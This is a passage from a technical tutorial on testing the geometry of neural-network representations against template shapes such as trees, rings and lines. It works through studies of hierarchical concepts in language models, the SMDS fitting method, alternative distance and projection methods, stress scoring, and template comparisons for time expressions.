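For the seasons tree, the split into siblings gives 2 + 2 = 4, and the other two splits each give 4 + 4 = 8. The test works because the two paths in each larger sum both cross the bridge between the two halves of the year, while the paths in the smallest sum never do. The gap of 4 is therefore twice the length of the bridge. If the seasons stand at the corners of a square, as they do on the circle with distances measured by chord, the sums are 2.83, 2.83 and 4. The two largest sums differ, so the square fails. A full table of distances matches the path lengths on some tree exactly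 when every set of four items passes.

Passing the test does little to identify which tree the points form. Four points on a straight line pass with sums of 2, 4 and 4, since a line is a tree without forks. Four equidistant clusters pass with three equal sums, since they are the leaves of a star. The semicircle fails because its two largest sums, 3.46 and 3, differ. The Pythagorean arrangement requires running the test on squared distances, because the unsquared distances can fail once the inner nodes are included.

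Measured distances never pass the test exactly, so researchers need to know how far they are from passing. The usual measure is *Gromov hyperbolicity*, which is found by taking half the gap between the two largest sums for every set of four items and keeping the largest result. This value scales with the distances, so it needs to be compared with the largest distance. For the square, it is 0.59, or 29 per cent of the largest distance.

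Points that are nearly equidistant for some other reason can also give a low value. Suppose, as in the earlier example with the months, the rest of each sentence puts any two seasons a further 10 units apart in directions unrelated to the year. Neighbouring seasons are then 10.10 apart and opposite ones 10.20. The hyperbolicity falls to about 1 per cent of the largest distance, although the seasons still form a perfect ring. A low value for raw representations is therefore evidence of a hierarchy only if random or shuffled vectors score clearly higher.

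### Curved space

Another way to accommodate forks is to use *hyperbolic* space instead of flat space. In hyperbolic space, a circle's circumference grows exponentially with its radius, much as the number of nodes in a tree grows with each level, so many branches can spread out in only two dimensions.

In a tree with three arms of length 5 joined at one point, the ends of any two arms are 10 apart. If the arms are spread evenly in a flat plane, the ends are only 8.66 apart, compared with 9.71 in the standard hyperbolic plane. Doubling the length of the arms doubles the error in the flat plane, but the error in the hyperbolic plane never exceeds 0.29. With long enough branches, any tree can be drawn in the hyperbolic plane with as small a relative error in its distances as one likes. Gromov hyperbolicity is named after hyperbolic space because it stays below a fixed limit there, however far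 apart the points are.

Chen, Fu and colleagues probed BERT in hyperbolic space in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021). Their hypothesis differs from the structural probe's because the same vectors have different distances under a hyperbolic rule. It also needs fewer dimensions, since each branch doesn't need a separate axis. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), Park, Choe and colleagues report finding no connection to hyperbolic geometry in language models, but their experiments concern angles in flat space, so this is weak evidence either way.

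### Categories at right angles

Park and colleagues' main claim is about the last step of a language model, where the model compares its final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The larger the dot product, the more probable the token. These stored vectors are called *unembeddings*. Google's small model Gemma-2B has 256,000 of them, each with 2,048 entries.

Park and colleagues represent a concept such as "animal" by a vector. Ideally, all animal words have the same dot product with that vector and all other words have a dot product of zero. Adding the vector to the model's final vector then makes animal words more probable. It should not change the odds of "dog" relative to "parrot", because the vector would then mean something more specific than "animal". Adding a vector changes the log-odds between two words by its dot product with the difference between their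 unembeddings, so the animal vector must be perpendicular to the difference between the unembeddings of "dog" and "parrot".

By the same reasoning, the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a refinement at right angles to it, the vector for "dog" adds another refinement, and so on down the hierarchy. Pythagoras' theorem then implies that the squared length of the vectors grows at each level, as it does under Hewitt and Manning's depth map. Park and colleagues don't require the refinements for "mammal" and "bird" to be perpendicular to each other or equal in length, so their geometry doesn't fix the distance between siblings and is looser than a Pythagorean tree.

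They also claim that the members of a natural category form a *simplex*, the general name for a triangle, a tetrahedron and their counterparts in higher dimensions. This claim is weaker than the cluster template, because the sides of a simplex can differ in length. Any four points form a simplex unless they lie in the same plane.

All of this holds only after *whitening*, which recentres the unembeddings and rescales them so that they spread out equally in every direction. A matching change to the final vectors leaves the model's predictions exactly the same, so the predictions give no reason to prefer one set of angles over the other. Park and colleagues choose whitening because it makes concepts that can vary independently perpendicular to each other. Without it, parent vectors and refinements are no longer at right angles. The claim therefore depends on how angles are measured, and Yao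 and colleagues ask researchers to state this dependence.

To test it, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words into a hierarchy of meanings. They took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words each in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector from 70 per cent of its words and tried it on the rest. The held-out words had roughly the predicted dot product with the vector, while random words had a dot product near zero. When the researchers shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the held-out words also had dot products near zero. Results with LLaMA-3-8B were largely similar.

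They also calculated how adding a vector would change the model's output. The vector from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by an average of only −0.06. But the reptile–mammal changes had a standard deviation of 1.22, so although they nearly cancelled across the categories, the odds for a typical pair of words shifted by a factor of about three in one direction or the other.

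### Would any categories do?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which expands the earlier post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, argues that these patterns appear nearly everywhere. Its authors ran Park and colleagues' code on lists of emotion words and on five meaningless categories, one of which began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". They report the same right angles and simplices for both, and for unembeddings filled with random numbers. Joy and sadness, which they expected to point in opposite directions, appeared perpendicular.

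Their explanation begins with a model that has only six tokens, a to f, and six dimensions. Whitening makes the six token vectors perpendicular. An invented category, "blegg", contains a, b and c, and its subcategory, "lant", contains only a. The post uses the sum of the three vectors as the blegg vector and states that it is perpendicular to the difference between lant and blegg. This is wrong for vectors of length 1, since the dot product is 1 − 3 = −2. But under Park and colleagues' definition, the blegg vector is the average of the three, which gives 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. With this correction, the argument holds, because even a meaningless hierarchy has the right angles that the theory predicts.

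Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all their vectors perpendicular. The post argues that the vectors will still be nearly perpendicular, because random vectors in 2,048 dimensions have cosines of around 0.02. Simplices arise even more easily, since a random point in such a large space almost never falls among a few others.

Kiho Park replied that the plot of joy and sadness did not use an estimated vector for joy. When he estimated one from the critics' word lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, and the cosine between the sadness vector and the difference of the two vectors was 0.68, so neither was close to zero. One would also expect a positive cosine between joy and sadness if they are siblings that share a component for "emotion".

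He accepted that the original experiments lacked baselines and added several. One replaces each category's parent with a random category, and the cosine between the parent and the refinement (child minus parent) moves far from zero. High dimension alone would predict this, because random vectors are then nearly perpendicular. If child and parent are perpendicular and equal in length, the cosine between the refinement and the parent is −0.71. So the near-perpendicularity of random vectors is not enough to make the refinement perpendicular to the parent. The blegg example works because the token in the subcategory is also one of the tokens averaged for the category.

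This overlap matters, because even the shuffled unembeddings, which have no meaningful categories, produce right angles as long as each child's words are a subset of its parent's. Park and colleagues then reduced the overlap by drawing a separate 70 per cent of the words for each category. If the word vectors are perpendicular and the parent is twice the size of the child, simple averages should then give a cosine of −0.24, because only 70 per cent of the child's sampled words are in the parent's sample. The cosine fell to around −0.2 for the shuffled vectors but stayed near zero for the real ones.

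This answers the objection about right angles for WordNet categories, because animal words that weren't used to estimate the animal vector still share its component, while shuffled words do not. But it doesn't make the simplices valid evidence. On the simplices, Park replies that the contribution is giving concept vectors a definite length, and that words should cluster at the corners, though in practice they scatter somewhat around them.

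### Trees from word statistics

The right angles may be real but not serve the purpose that Park and colleagues propose. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) find that how often two words appear near each other in text, corrected for how common each word is, falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them in WordNet. They prove that, with this pattern, the main axes of a symmetric tree split it from coarse to fine. In a tree of organisms, the first axis varies only with depth, the next separates plants from animals, and the following two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

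Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on trees of 15 words, with up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. They used the unembeddings of Gemma 2B and vectors from word2vec, an older method that gives every word one fixed vector based on such statistics. In both, the main axes matched the predicted ones much better than after shuffling, and for Gemma the conclusion was similar with and without whitening. Vectors built from the fitted statistics alone also reproduced the near-perpendicular refinements. They conclude that the geometry need not reflect a mechanism devoted to hierarchy.

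Their result is also relevant to the choice of template. For the organisms, they fit the dot product between words d steps apart as 1.967·e^(−1.235d). The third row below shows these dot products converted into distances. Siblings are pairs such as bird and fish, and cousins are pairs such as bird and flower.

| Rule | Siblings | Cousins | Cousins ÷ siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | 2 | 4 | 2 |
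| Squared distance equals path length | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Fitted word statistics | 1.90 | 1.98 | 1.04 |
| Equidistant clusters | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The distances from the word statistics follow the order of the tree but are almost equal. Without a learned map, vectors with these distances would look more like separate clusters than a tree of path lengths, even though the tree generated them.

The tree is partly the researcher's choice. A WordNet category can have more than one parent. Park and colleagues use one of the parents, while Nava and Wyart keep the one that gives the longest path from the root. Nava and Wyart also skip intermediate words that are unsuitable for their test, which shortens some paths. Each decision changes the number of steps between words, and therefore any template based on those step counts.

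Unembeddings are the same in every sentence and cover only single tokens, so they leave out most of what happens inside a model. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied intermediate layers and longer names, such as "Babe Ruth". For each level of a hierarchy, they estimated a linear map from the representation of a child to that of its parent, and used it to derive a direction for each parent. They tested this method on parts of the tree they had not used for fitting, assigning each item to the parent whose direction matched best. After excluding items whose parents Llama 3.1 8B could not identify when asked, they correctly assigned 68 per cent of locations, 72 per cent of organisms and 93 per cent of organisations in that model, but only 52 per cent of research topics. In one error, the method correctly placed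 the dolphin among the cetaceans but then placed it among the fish.

These maps show which nodes belong under which, but they don't test how far apart nodes on different branches are. *Emergence of phonemic, syntactic, and semantic representations in artificial neural networks* (Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a distance test. Nava and Wyart cite it for the finding that linear maps of language-model activations can recover distances in WordNet.

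### The tree template in SMDS

UKP Lab's list of shapes in the SMDS package includes a hierarchical one, "for hierarchical/tree-structured data", but gives no formula for its distances. The package's front page, UKP Lab's *SMDS by Shape Wizards*, names it among the shapes that an automatic search tries by default. A report that the hierarchical template fitted best is therefore incomplete without the distance rule, the tree and the treatment of inner nodes. Writing a custom shape makes these explicit. SMDS fits squared distances between projected points to squared ideal distances, so a custom shape that returns the square root of the path length reproduces Hewitt and Manning's rule.

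The number of dimensions matters more for a tree than for a line or a circle. The example on the front page searches in two dimensions, which is too few even for the four seasons. Since the two smaller eigenvalues are equal, a two-dimensional version would arbitrarily keep one pair of siblings apart and merge the other. Tiblias and colleagues use three dimensions, which is still too few for a larger tree. Eight leaves that split in two at three levels have path lengths of 2, 4 and 6 and eigenvalues of 54, 14, 14, 2, 2, 2 and 2. Three dimensions keep 91 per cent of the spread but place every leaf at the same point as its sibling. For comparison, Sakata and colleagues found that hierarchical information in their models took up about 150 to 250 dimensions.

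With few groups and enough dimensions, a linear map can fit the tree too easily. It can turn the cluster template's regular tetrahedron into the seasons tree by stretching one axis by a factor of 2.65 and rescaling the result. If the network's four season centroids were equidistant, they would therefore fit the tree perfectly in three dimensions, even though autumn would be no nearer to winter than to spring.

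## Collecting representations and fitting a template to them

To compare a template with a network, a researcher records the network's representations of many labelled inputs and fits them to the template's distances. Fitting methods differ in how much they can rotate, stretch or discard before comparing the representations with the template, and a method that can change more can fit more shapes. For example, season centroids that are equally far apart fit the seasons tree only if the method can stretch one axis.

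### Choosing what to record

Each prompt in the date task of Tiblias and colleagues describes three people who did the same thing on different dates, then asks who did it first. The label is that person's date. Names, actions and dates vary at random so that the shape does not depend on one wording. The date prompts had an average BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, of 0.82. The month prompts of Engels and colleagues scored 0.96, so they differed in little besides the month.

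Tiblias and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly and used at most 500 representations per fit. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) found in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that such rules can change a result. They studied vowels, for which the correct shape is known: each vowel has a position on a plane whose coordinates are the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract. They compared distances on this plane with distances in 27 computer representations of sound, for fifteen languages. Researchers often drop very short vowels because their resonances are hard to measure, but they don't agree on a minimum length. In Polish, simple spectral measurements matched the plane better than trained speech models did, but changing the minimum length shrank their lead from 0.047 to 0.002 on a correlation scale. One could check how keeping only correct answers affected Tiblias and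 colleagues' results for dates by repeating the fit with all the prompts.

The shape found also depends on the token position. The last token of a time such as 19:37 covers only the minutes, though attention can add information about the hour. Tiblias and colleagues found a clear circle at that token but no organised shape at the last token of the prompt. They suggest that the two times in each prompt may interfere with each other at the prompt's last token, or that the model stores nothing relevant there.

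A model with dozens of layers gives the researcher dozens of chances to find a good fit. Khaous and Wisniewski compared the best layer of deep models with baselines that had fewer layers to choose from, and estimated that this extra choice accounted for 46 per cent of the deep models' apparent advantage. One remedy is to pick the layer with one set of prompts and score it with another. Any baseline or shuffled-label control should also be scored at its own best layer.

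Each label then needs a numerical value. In the duration task, "7 days" and "1 week" have the same value, so a template treats them as identical despite the different words. A poor choice of numbers can make a template meaningless. In one task, Tiblias and colleagues asked which person did something in a warm month or a cold month. The circle scored exactly zero in every model, while the other six templates tied. This is probably because the two labels were 0 and 1, which are the same point on a circle, so the template required no distance between any two sentences.

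### Single points or centroids

A researcher can fit each sentence's representation separately or first average the representations of sentences that share a label. Averaging reduces differences caused by the rest of the sentence. In the earlier ring of months, where other details put any two sentences a further 10 units apart, opposite months were only 2 per cent farther apart than neighbours. If those details vary independently of the month, averaging n sentences per month divides their contribution by √n. With 100 sentences per month, their contribution falls from 10 units to 1, and opposite months are twice as far apart as neighbours. With 10,000, it falls to 0.1, and opposite months are 3.8 times as far apart as neighbours, close to the ring's true ratio of 3.9.

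Averaging can't remove details that correlate with the label. If the winter sentences mention snow more often, the winter centroid will partly represent snow. Any noise left after averaging also makes centroids look too far apart, because on average it adds to every squared distance. Neuroscientists correct for this with cross-validated distances, which *A Flow Matching Framework for Neural Representational Dissimilarity* (Ye and Wei, 2026) lists among the common choices. They split the data in half, calculate the difference between two centroids in each half, and take the dot product of the two differences. The noise in the two halves is unrelated, so it cancels on average.

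The type of average seems to matter less. When Khaous and Wisniewski replaced the mean with the median, the result of their comparison changed by only 2.3 per cent of the range from untrained networks to a perfect match.

Centroids hide the spread within each label, so four tight clusters and four overlapping clouds can have the same centroids. They are also of little use when labels are nearly continuous, as with 500 sentences spread over 365 dates.

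Centroids cause a more serious problem when the method learns a map. Twelve centroids in a space of hundreds of dimensions will almost always span eleven dimensions, and a linear map can then send them to any twelve positions. They would therefore fit a line, a ring and a tree equally well, with no error. Centroids suit methods that use the distances as they are, but a learned map needs individual points, with some held back for testing.

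### Fitting a template by SMDS

SMDS has four steps. To illustrate them, suppose a toy network's representations have three numbers each, and there are eight training sentences, two for each season.

| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 2 | 0 | 5 and −5 |
| Spring | 0 | 1 | 5 and −5 |
| Summer | −2 | 0 | 5 and −5 |
| Autumn | 0 | −1 | 5 and −5 |

In the first two numbers, the seasons form an oval twice as long as it is wide. The third number varies most but is unrelated to the season.

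The first step uses MDS to turn the template into target coordinates. For the circle with chord distances, the targets are winter (1, 0), spring (0, 1), summer (−1, 0) and autumn (0, −1). The two sentences about each season get the same target. The targets are the rows of a table Y, and the representations are the rows of a table X.

The second step, centring, subtracts the average row from each table. In this example, both averages are already zero.

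The third step finds the projection W that brings the representations close to their targets:

W = YᵀX(XᵀX + αI)⁻¹

YᵀX measures how strongly each number in the representation varies with each target coordinate. XᵀX measures how much the numbers vary, individually and together. I is the identity matrix, and α is a penalty that Tiblias and colleagues set to 0.1. This procedure is called *ridge regression*.

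The three numbers in the toy network are uncorrelated, so each weight is a simple fraction. The products of the first number and the first target coordinate add up to 8, and the squares of the first number add up to 16, so its weight is 8/(16 + 0.1) = 0.497. The second number gets a weight of 4/(4 + 0.1) = 0.976 for the second coordinate. The third gets a weight of zero because its values cancel within each season.

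The fourth step is to project sentences that were not used in the fit. Suppose a new spring sentence has the representation (0.3, 0.9, 4). Its predicted position is (0.15, 0.88), near the spring target at (0, 1). A new winter sentence at (2.2, −0.1, −6) is projected to (1.09, −0.10). The two sentences are 10.2 apart in the original space and 1.36 apart after projection, close to the template distance of 1.41. The fit's score comes from comparing projected distances with template distances over all pairs of held-out sentences.

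SMDS produces a picture whether or not the data has any structure. The example in UKP Lab's software guide, *How to use SMDS by Shape Wizards?!*, fits the cluster template to random numbers with random labels and still produces an ordinary set of two-dimensional positions.

### Why SMDS fits positions instead of distances

The stated aim of SMDS is to match distances. Tiblias and colleagues define the error as

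L = Σ (‖W(x_i − x_j)‖² − d_ij²)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of sentences, and d_ij is the ideal distance between sentences i and j. The 500 sentences in a fit form 124,750 pairs. The error also involves fourth powers of the weights, so in general no formula gives the minimum, and a computer has to search for it step by step. The regression error involves only squares, so a single formula gives the best W. Speed matters because the study covers more than sixty thousand fits.

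If a projection puts every sentence exactly on its target, every distance is also correct, so regression and minimising the distance error share that solution. When the fit is imperfect, regression places points too close to the centre. If the representations explain 64 per cent of the variation in the targets, regression shrinks a ring of radius 1 to a typical radius of 0.8. Minimising the distance error would shrink it less, to about 0.86 if the noise is Gaussian. Because SMDS uses regression, it can make distances too short even when the shape is right.

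Hewitt and Manning's structural probe has to fit the distances between words in a sentence's grammatical tree directly. Each sentence has its own tree, and the tree's distances determine the positions of its words only up to a rotation, so the words of different sentences have no common set of target positions.

### What the penalty does

Without the penalty, the formula for W needs the inverse of XᵀX, which doesn't exist when each representation has more numbers than there are sentences. The models that Tiblias and colleagues studied have at least 2,048 numbers per representation, and each fit uses at most 500 sentences. Infinitely many projections could then put nearly every training sentence on its target, whatever the template. The penalty selects a single projection by favouring small weights. The fit to the training sentences is still uninformative, so the score has to come from held-out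 sentences.

The penalty shrinks the projection most along directions in which the representations vary little, so a large penalty can make a narrow ring look like a line. If α were 4 in the toy network, the weight on the first number would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 and the weight on the second from 1 to 0.5. The projected seasons would then form an oval with half-widths of 0.8 and 0.5 instead of a circle.

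The strength of the penalty also depends on the scale of the representations. Multiplying every representation by 10 multiplies XᵀX by 100, which makes the same α a hundred times weaker. If a model's vectors are longer in later layers, a fixed α penalises those layers less. It is safer to choose α separately for each layer using held-out sentences, and to follow the same procedure for every template.

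### Comparing distances without learning a map

SMDS in effect learns a distance. As Tiblias and colleagues show, the squared distance after projection is (x_i − x_j)ᵀM(x_i − x_j), where M = WᵀW, so the fit determines how much each direction counts. In *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), the researcher sets this weighting in advance by choosing a distance formula. RSA uses that formula to calculate the distances between representations, usually using centroids, and correlates them with the template's distances. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes a typical version that uses Euclidean distances between averaged responses and a rank correlation, and notes that this version is sensitive only to the order of the distances.

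For the four centroids in the toy network, the choice of distance determines whether the circle fits at all.

| Distance | Neighbouring seasons | Winter–summer | Spring–autumn | Rank correlation with the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 2.24 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Cosine, measured from the centre | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Euclidean after whitening | 2 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 1 |

*Euclidean* distance measures the oval without rescaling it. Spring and autumn lie on its long sides, closer to each other than to winter or summer, so the order of the distances doesn't match the circle. Euclidean distance is the right choice for studying the shape in the network's own units, but irrelevant directions with large variation can dominate it.

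*Cosine* distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it ignores their length. This turns the oval into a circle, but it can also split a line into two clusters. If four durations are evenly spaced on a straight line through the centre, the cosine distance is 0 between durations on the same side and 2 between durations on opposite sides. *Correlation* distance works the same way after subtracting the average of each vector's entries from that vector. Both are useful when only the pattern of activity matters, not its strength.

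*Whitening*, the rescaling that Park and colleagues applied to unembeddings, also turns the oval into a circle. In the table, it uses the variation across all eight sentences. Whitening twelve centroids by their own variation would be a mistake, because if they span eleven dimensions, they all become equidistant and fit the cluster template whatever shape they had before. The *Mahalanobis* distance that Ye and Wei describe instead uses the variation among responses to the same condition, so it gives less weight to directions in which sentences about the same season differ. It suits cases where this variation is large and there are enough sentences to estimate it.

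*Geodesic* distance is measured along the curve or surface on which the points lie. In *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026) compare a flat sheet with the same sheet rolled up. Distances along the surface are identical in the two sheets, but the sheets look very different under methods based on straight-line distances. They argue that distances along the surface are more informative about a network's computation. In template tests, using these distances favours lines and rings over particular bends. If the years follow a U-shaped curve, distances along it match the line template, while straight-line distances match the semicircle. Distances along a ring match the step circle. No points in flat space can form that template, but RSA can still use it because RSA compares tables of distances and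 needs no coordinates.

Estimating distances along a curve from a few points is risky. A common method is to link nearby points and measure the shortest path through the links. In the toy network, spring and autumn are the closest pair, so any rule that links neighbouring seasons by their closeness also links spring to autumn, creating a shortcut across the ring.

Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, also use paths, but they average over many of them. They turn a table of similarities into the probabilities of a random walk between items, then compare two networks after several steps. More steps emphasise coarser structure. For the seasons tree, whose eigenvalues are 14, 2 and 2, two steps square these to 196, 4 and 4, so the split between the cold and warm halves counts 49 times as much as a split between siblings, instead of 7 times. They tested the method on pairs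 of networks, but this calculation suggests it could also help to test the top level of a hierarchy, while making the lower levels harder to test.

Ye and Wei hold that no distance is best for every purpose. They propose one for when the researcher knows what shape the cloud of responses to a single condition should have. Their method fits a template cloud to each condition by shifting, rotating and scaling it, then compares the fitted clouds. Because the template describes each condition separately, the method doesn't test whether the seasons together form a ring. Their general framework also estimates familiar distances. It showed no advantage over standard estimators on simple clouds, though they report benefits when the clouds are complicated or the conditions vary continuously. Standard distances therefore remain a reasonable choice for items such as months.

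Whichever distance is used, the correlation should be compared with baselines. In Khaous and Wisniewski's study, trained speech and audio models had a median correlation of 0.90 with the vowel plane, but simple spectral features reached 0.85, untrained networks 0.50, and a model trained on images 0.33. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) makes the related point that one can interpret a rising similarity score only by identifying which relations the measure preserves.

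The choice of items can matter more than the choice of distance. Khaous and Wisniewski measured the gap between trained models and spectral features for many random selections of five English vowels. The gap differed by 0.146 on average between two selections, although the gap itself was only 0.055. The ranking of the models also varied greatly between such small selections. Five vowels form ten pairs, and the four seasons form only six, so an RSA result for the seasons would be fragile. A researcher should list every item and, if there are enough, repeat the analysis with different subsets.

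### Other ways to choose a projection

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) ignores the labels and ranks directions by spread. In the toy network, the third number accounts for 91 per cent of the spread, the first for 7 and the second for 2. A plot of the first two components would therefore separate winter from summer but put spring and autumn in the same place. Running PCA on the centroids would recover the oval, because the third number averages out. PCA is a good first look because it can't create a shape from the labels, but it can produce arches where no circular variable exists.

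*Linear discriminant analysis* (LDA) finds directions in which the groups are far apart compared with the spread within them. In the toy network it would ignore the third number, since the seasons don't differ in it. LDA treats labels as names with no order, so any order in its plot comes from the representations. But with many dimensions and few sentences, LDA can place all the groups almost equally far apart. This may be why it sorted the dates into unordered clusters for Tiblias and colleagues. LDA favours clusters and is most useful for testing whether groups are separable.

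*Partial least squares* (PLS) finds the directions that vary most strongly with the label's number. It favours a line and treats the gaps between label values as meaningful. If the toy network's seasons are numbered from 0 to 3, the first PLS direction puts them in the order winter, spring, autumn, summer, because a straight line cannot follow a ring all the way round. PLS suits quantities such as population or duration, once the researcher has chosen between the number itself and its logarithm.

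A *circular probe* is a regression that predicts the cosine and sine of the label's angle. SMDS with the circle template and the same penalty gives the same answer, because the template's coordinates are that cosine and sine, apart from a possible shift and rotation. With the line template, SMDS is ordinary regression on the label. Tiblias and colleagues point out that one can skip MDS if the coordinates are already known, and UKP Lab's package accepts targets that the researcher supplies. MDS helps with shapes whose coordinates are not obvious. If a circular probe fits well, one can read the time of year from the representations, but this is weak evidence for a ring, because the probe would also fit twelve tight, equidistant clusters perfectly.

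### Allowing only rotation and scaling

*Procrustes* fitting is much stricter. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), two representations are alike under this method if rotating or reflecting one brings it close to the other. When fitting a template, researchers usually also allow the whole template to be scaled by a single factor, since its units are arbitrary. The template that fits best is the one whose proportions match those of the representations, so Procrustes is the right method for testing whether the months form a circle and not just a loop.

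In the toy network, the best scale for the four centroids is 0.6. This puts winter and summer 1.2 from the centre and spring and autumn 0.6 from it, although the template requires 1 for all four. The squared error is 10 per cent of the template's total spread. SMDS without a penalty has no error because it can stretch the oval's short axis. Yao and colleagues ask researchers to state which transformations preserve their claim, and that choice determines whether the stretch counts as an error.

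The template has two dimensions and the representations may have thousands, so Procrustes also needs a rule for the remaining directions. Khaous and Wisniewski note that the method's definition doesn't include one. Giving the template extra coordinates of zero is better than ignoring everything outside the plane in which the centroids best match the ring, because any spread outside the plane then counts as error. Twelve equidistant centroids, for example, span 11 dimensions. With the extra zeros, the ring would account for only 2 of those dimensions, or 18 per cent of the centroids' spread. Without them, the same centroids would fit perfectly, because their projection onto a suitable plane is a regular twelve-sided polygon.

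The table below lists the methods roughly in order of how freely they can reshape the representations, from least to most. If a shape fits under SMDS but not under Procrustes, the SMDS fit either stretched the representations or left out much of their spread.

| Method | What it may change | Shape it favours | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Nothing, once the distance is chosen | Depends on the distance | Centroids of many items, with a distance chosen in advance |
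| Procrustes | Rotation, reflection and overall scale | The template with the right proportions | Claims about exact geometry |
| PCA | Discards the directions of least spread | Whatever varies most | A first look, without labels |
| LDA | Weights directions to separate the groups | Clusters | Separability of unordered groups |
| PLS | Weights directions by how they vary with the label | A line on the label's scale | Ordered quantities with a known scale |
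| Circular probe | Any linear map to a sine and cosine | A circle | Reading a cyclic label from single points |
| SMDS | Any linear map to the template's coordinates | Whichever template the researcher supplies | Comparing several templates on held-out points |

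## Scoring the fit and ranking rival shapes

SMDS produces a projection for every template, including the wrong ones. To choose between templates, researchers need to measure how badly each projection reproduces its template's distances. They also need to know whether a difference between two templates' scores would hold for a different set of sentences.

### Stress on held-out sentences

Tiblias and colleagues measure *stress*, and they calculate it only on sentences that they left out of the fit. For every pair of these sentences, they subtract the template's distance from the projected distance and square the result. They add up the squares and divide by the sum of the squared template distances:

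S = Σ (‖W(x_i − x_j)‖ − d_ij)² / Σ d_ij²

The division removes the template's units, so a template in steps and a template in radii give comparable numbers.

In the toy network, the fit to the chord circle gave weights of 0.497 and 0.976. Suppose the four held-out sentences are the earlier ones about winter (2.2, −0.1, −6) and spring (0.3, 0.9, 4), plus one about summer at (−1.8, 0.2, 3) and one about autumn at (0.1, −1.2, −2).

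| Pair | Projected distance | Template distance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter–spring | 1.36 | 1.41 | 0.0032 |
| Spring–summer | 1.25 | 1.41 | 0.0279 |
| Summer–autumn | 1.66 | 1.41 | 0.0606 |
| Autumn–winter | 1.50 | 1.41 | 0.0068 |
| Winter–summer | 2.01 | 2 | 0.0001 |
| Spring–autumn | 2.05 | 2 | 0.0026 |

The squared errors add up to 0.101 and the squared template distances to 16, so S is 0.0063. The square root of S is easier to interpret. It is 0.08 here, so a typical error is 8 per cent of a typical distance. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, which is 5.06 in this example with natural logarithms. Higher scores are better, and a gain of 0.1 means about 10 per cent less stress. A projection that put every sentence at the same point would score 0, so a negative score means a worse fit than that.

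Stress favours templates with more dimensions. On a line, any error in a point's position changes its distances to other points, but on a plane, an error at right angles to the direction of another point hardly changes the distance to it. If small random errors are equally large in every direction and make up the same share of the spread, a two-dimensional template has half the stress of a line, and a three-dimensional template has a third. On the logarithmic scale, the plane gains 0.69 over the line without explaining any more of the variation, so a circle that beats a line by less than this may not be the better description.

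### Repeating the fit

A single split into training and held-out sentences may happen to favour one template, so Tiblias and colleagues use *cross-validation*, which repeats the split. They divide the sentences into ten groups, fit the projection to nine and score it on the tenth, repeating this until each group has been the test set once. They do all of this five times with different groups, which gives 50 scores for each template. With 500 sentences, each fit uses 450 for training and 50 for testing. The average score shows how well the projection works on new sentences of the same kind.

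*Bootstrapping* simulates drawing a new sample. The researcher draws 500 sentences at random from the original 500, putting each one back before the next draw. Some sentences appear several times, and about 184 don't appear at all and can serve as the test set. Tiblias and colleagues ran 500 such resamples. The variation among the scores shows how much a result depends on which sentences were sampled. Bootstrap scores tend to be lower than cross-validation scores, probably because each fit uses only about 316 different sentences. For dates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for example, the circle scores 2.502 under cross-validation and 2.268 under bootstrapping.

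Neither procedure tests a different wording of the prompt or new values of the label, because every resample comes from the same set of sentences.

### Seven templates and eight models

The main comparison by Tiblias and colleagues, published in a journal in February 2026, covers five kinds of time expression: calendar dates, times of day, durations from one day to four years, frequencies from daily to once every six years, and twentieth-century historical events. An event prompt gives a birthday indirectly, as in "Emma was born on the day Pius X became Pope", so the model has to recall the year.

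The researchers fitted all seven templates to three small instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and gemma-2-2b. They repeated the analysis on the base versions of these models and on larger Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They left the 70-billion-parameter model out of the bootstrap because it would have taken too much computation.

These are the bootstrap scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on every kind except times of day:

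| Template | Dates | Durations | Frequencies | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle by chord | 2.268 | 1.865 | 1.782 | 1.710 |
| Circle by steps | 2.211 | 1.726 | 1.321 | 1.781 |
| Semicircle | 2.146 | 2.103 | 1.833 | 1.985 |
| Logarithmic semicircle | 1.956 | 2.345 | 2.020 | 1.921 |
| Line | 1.854 | 1.866 | 1.805 | 1.808 |
| Logarithmic line | 1.225 | 2.943 | 3.573 | 1.743 |
| Cluster | 0.462 | 1.159 | 1.120 | 0.584 |

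The circle fits the dates best, the logarithmic line fits the durations and frequencies, and the semicircle fits the events. These fits are plausible because the calendar repeats, while durations and history do not. Clusters score badly on dates and events partly because three dimensions can't hold hundreds of equidistant groups.

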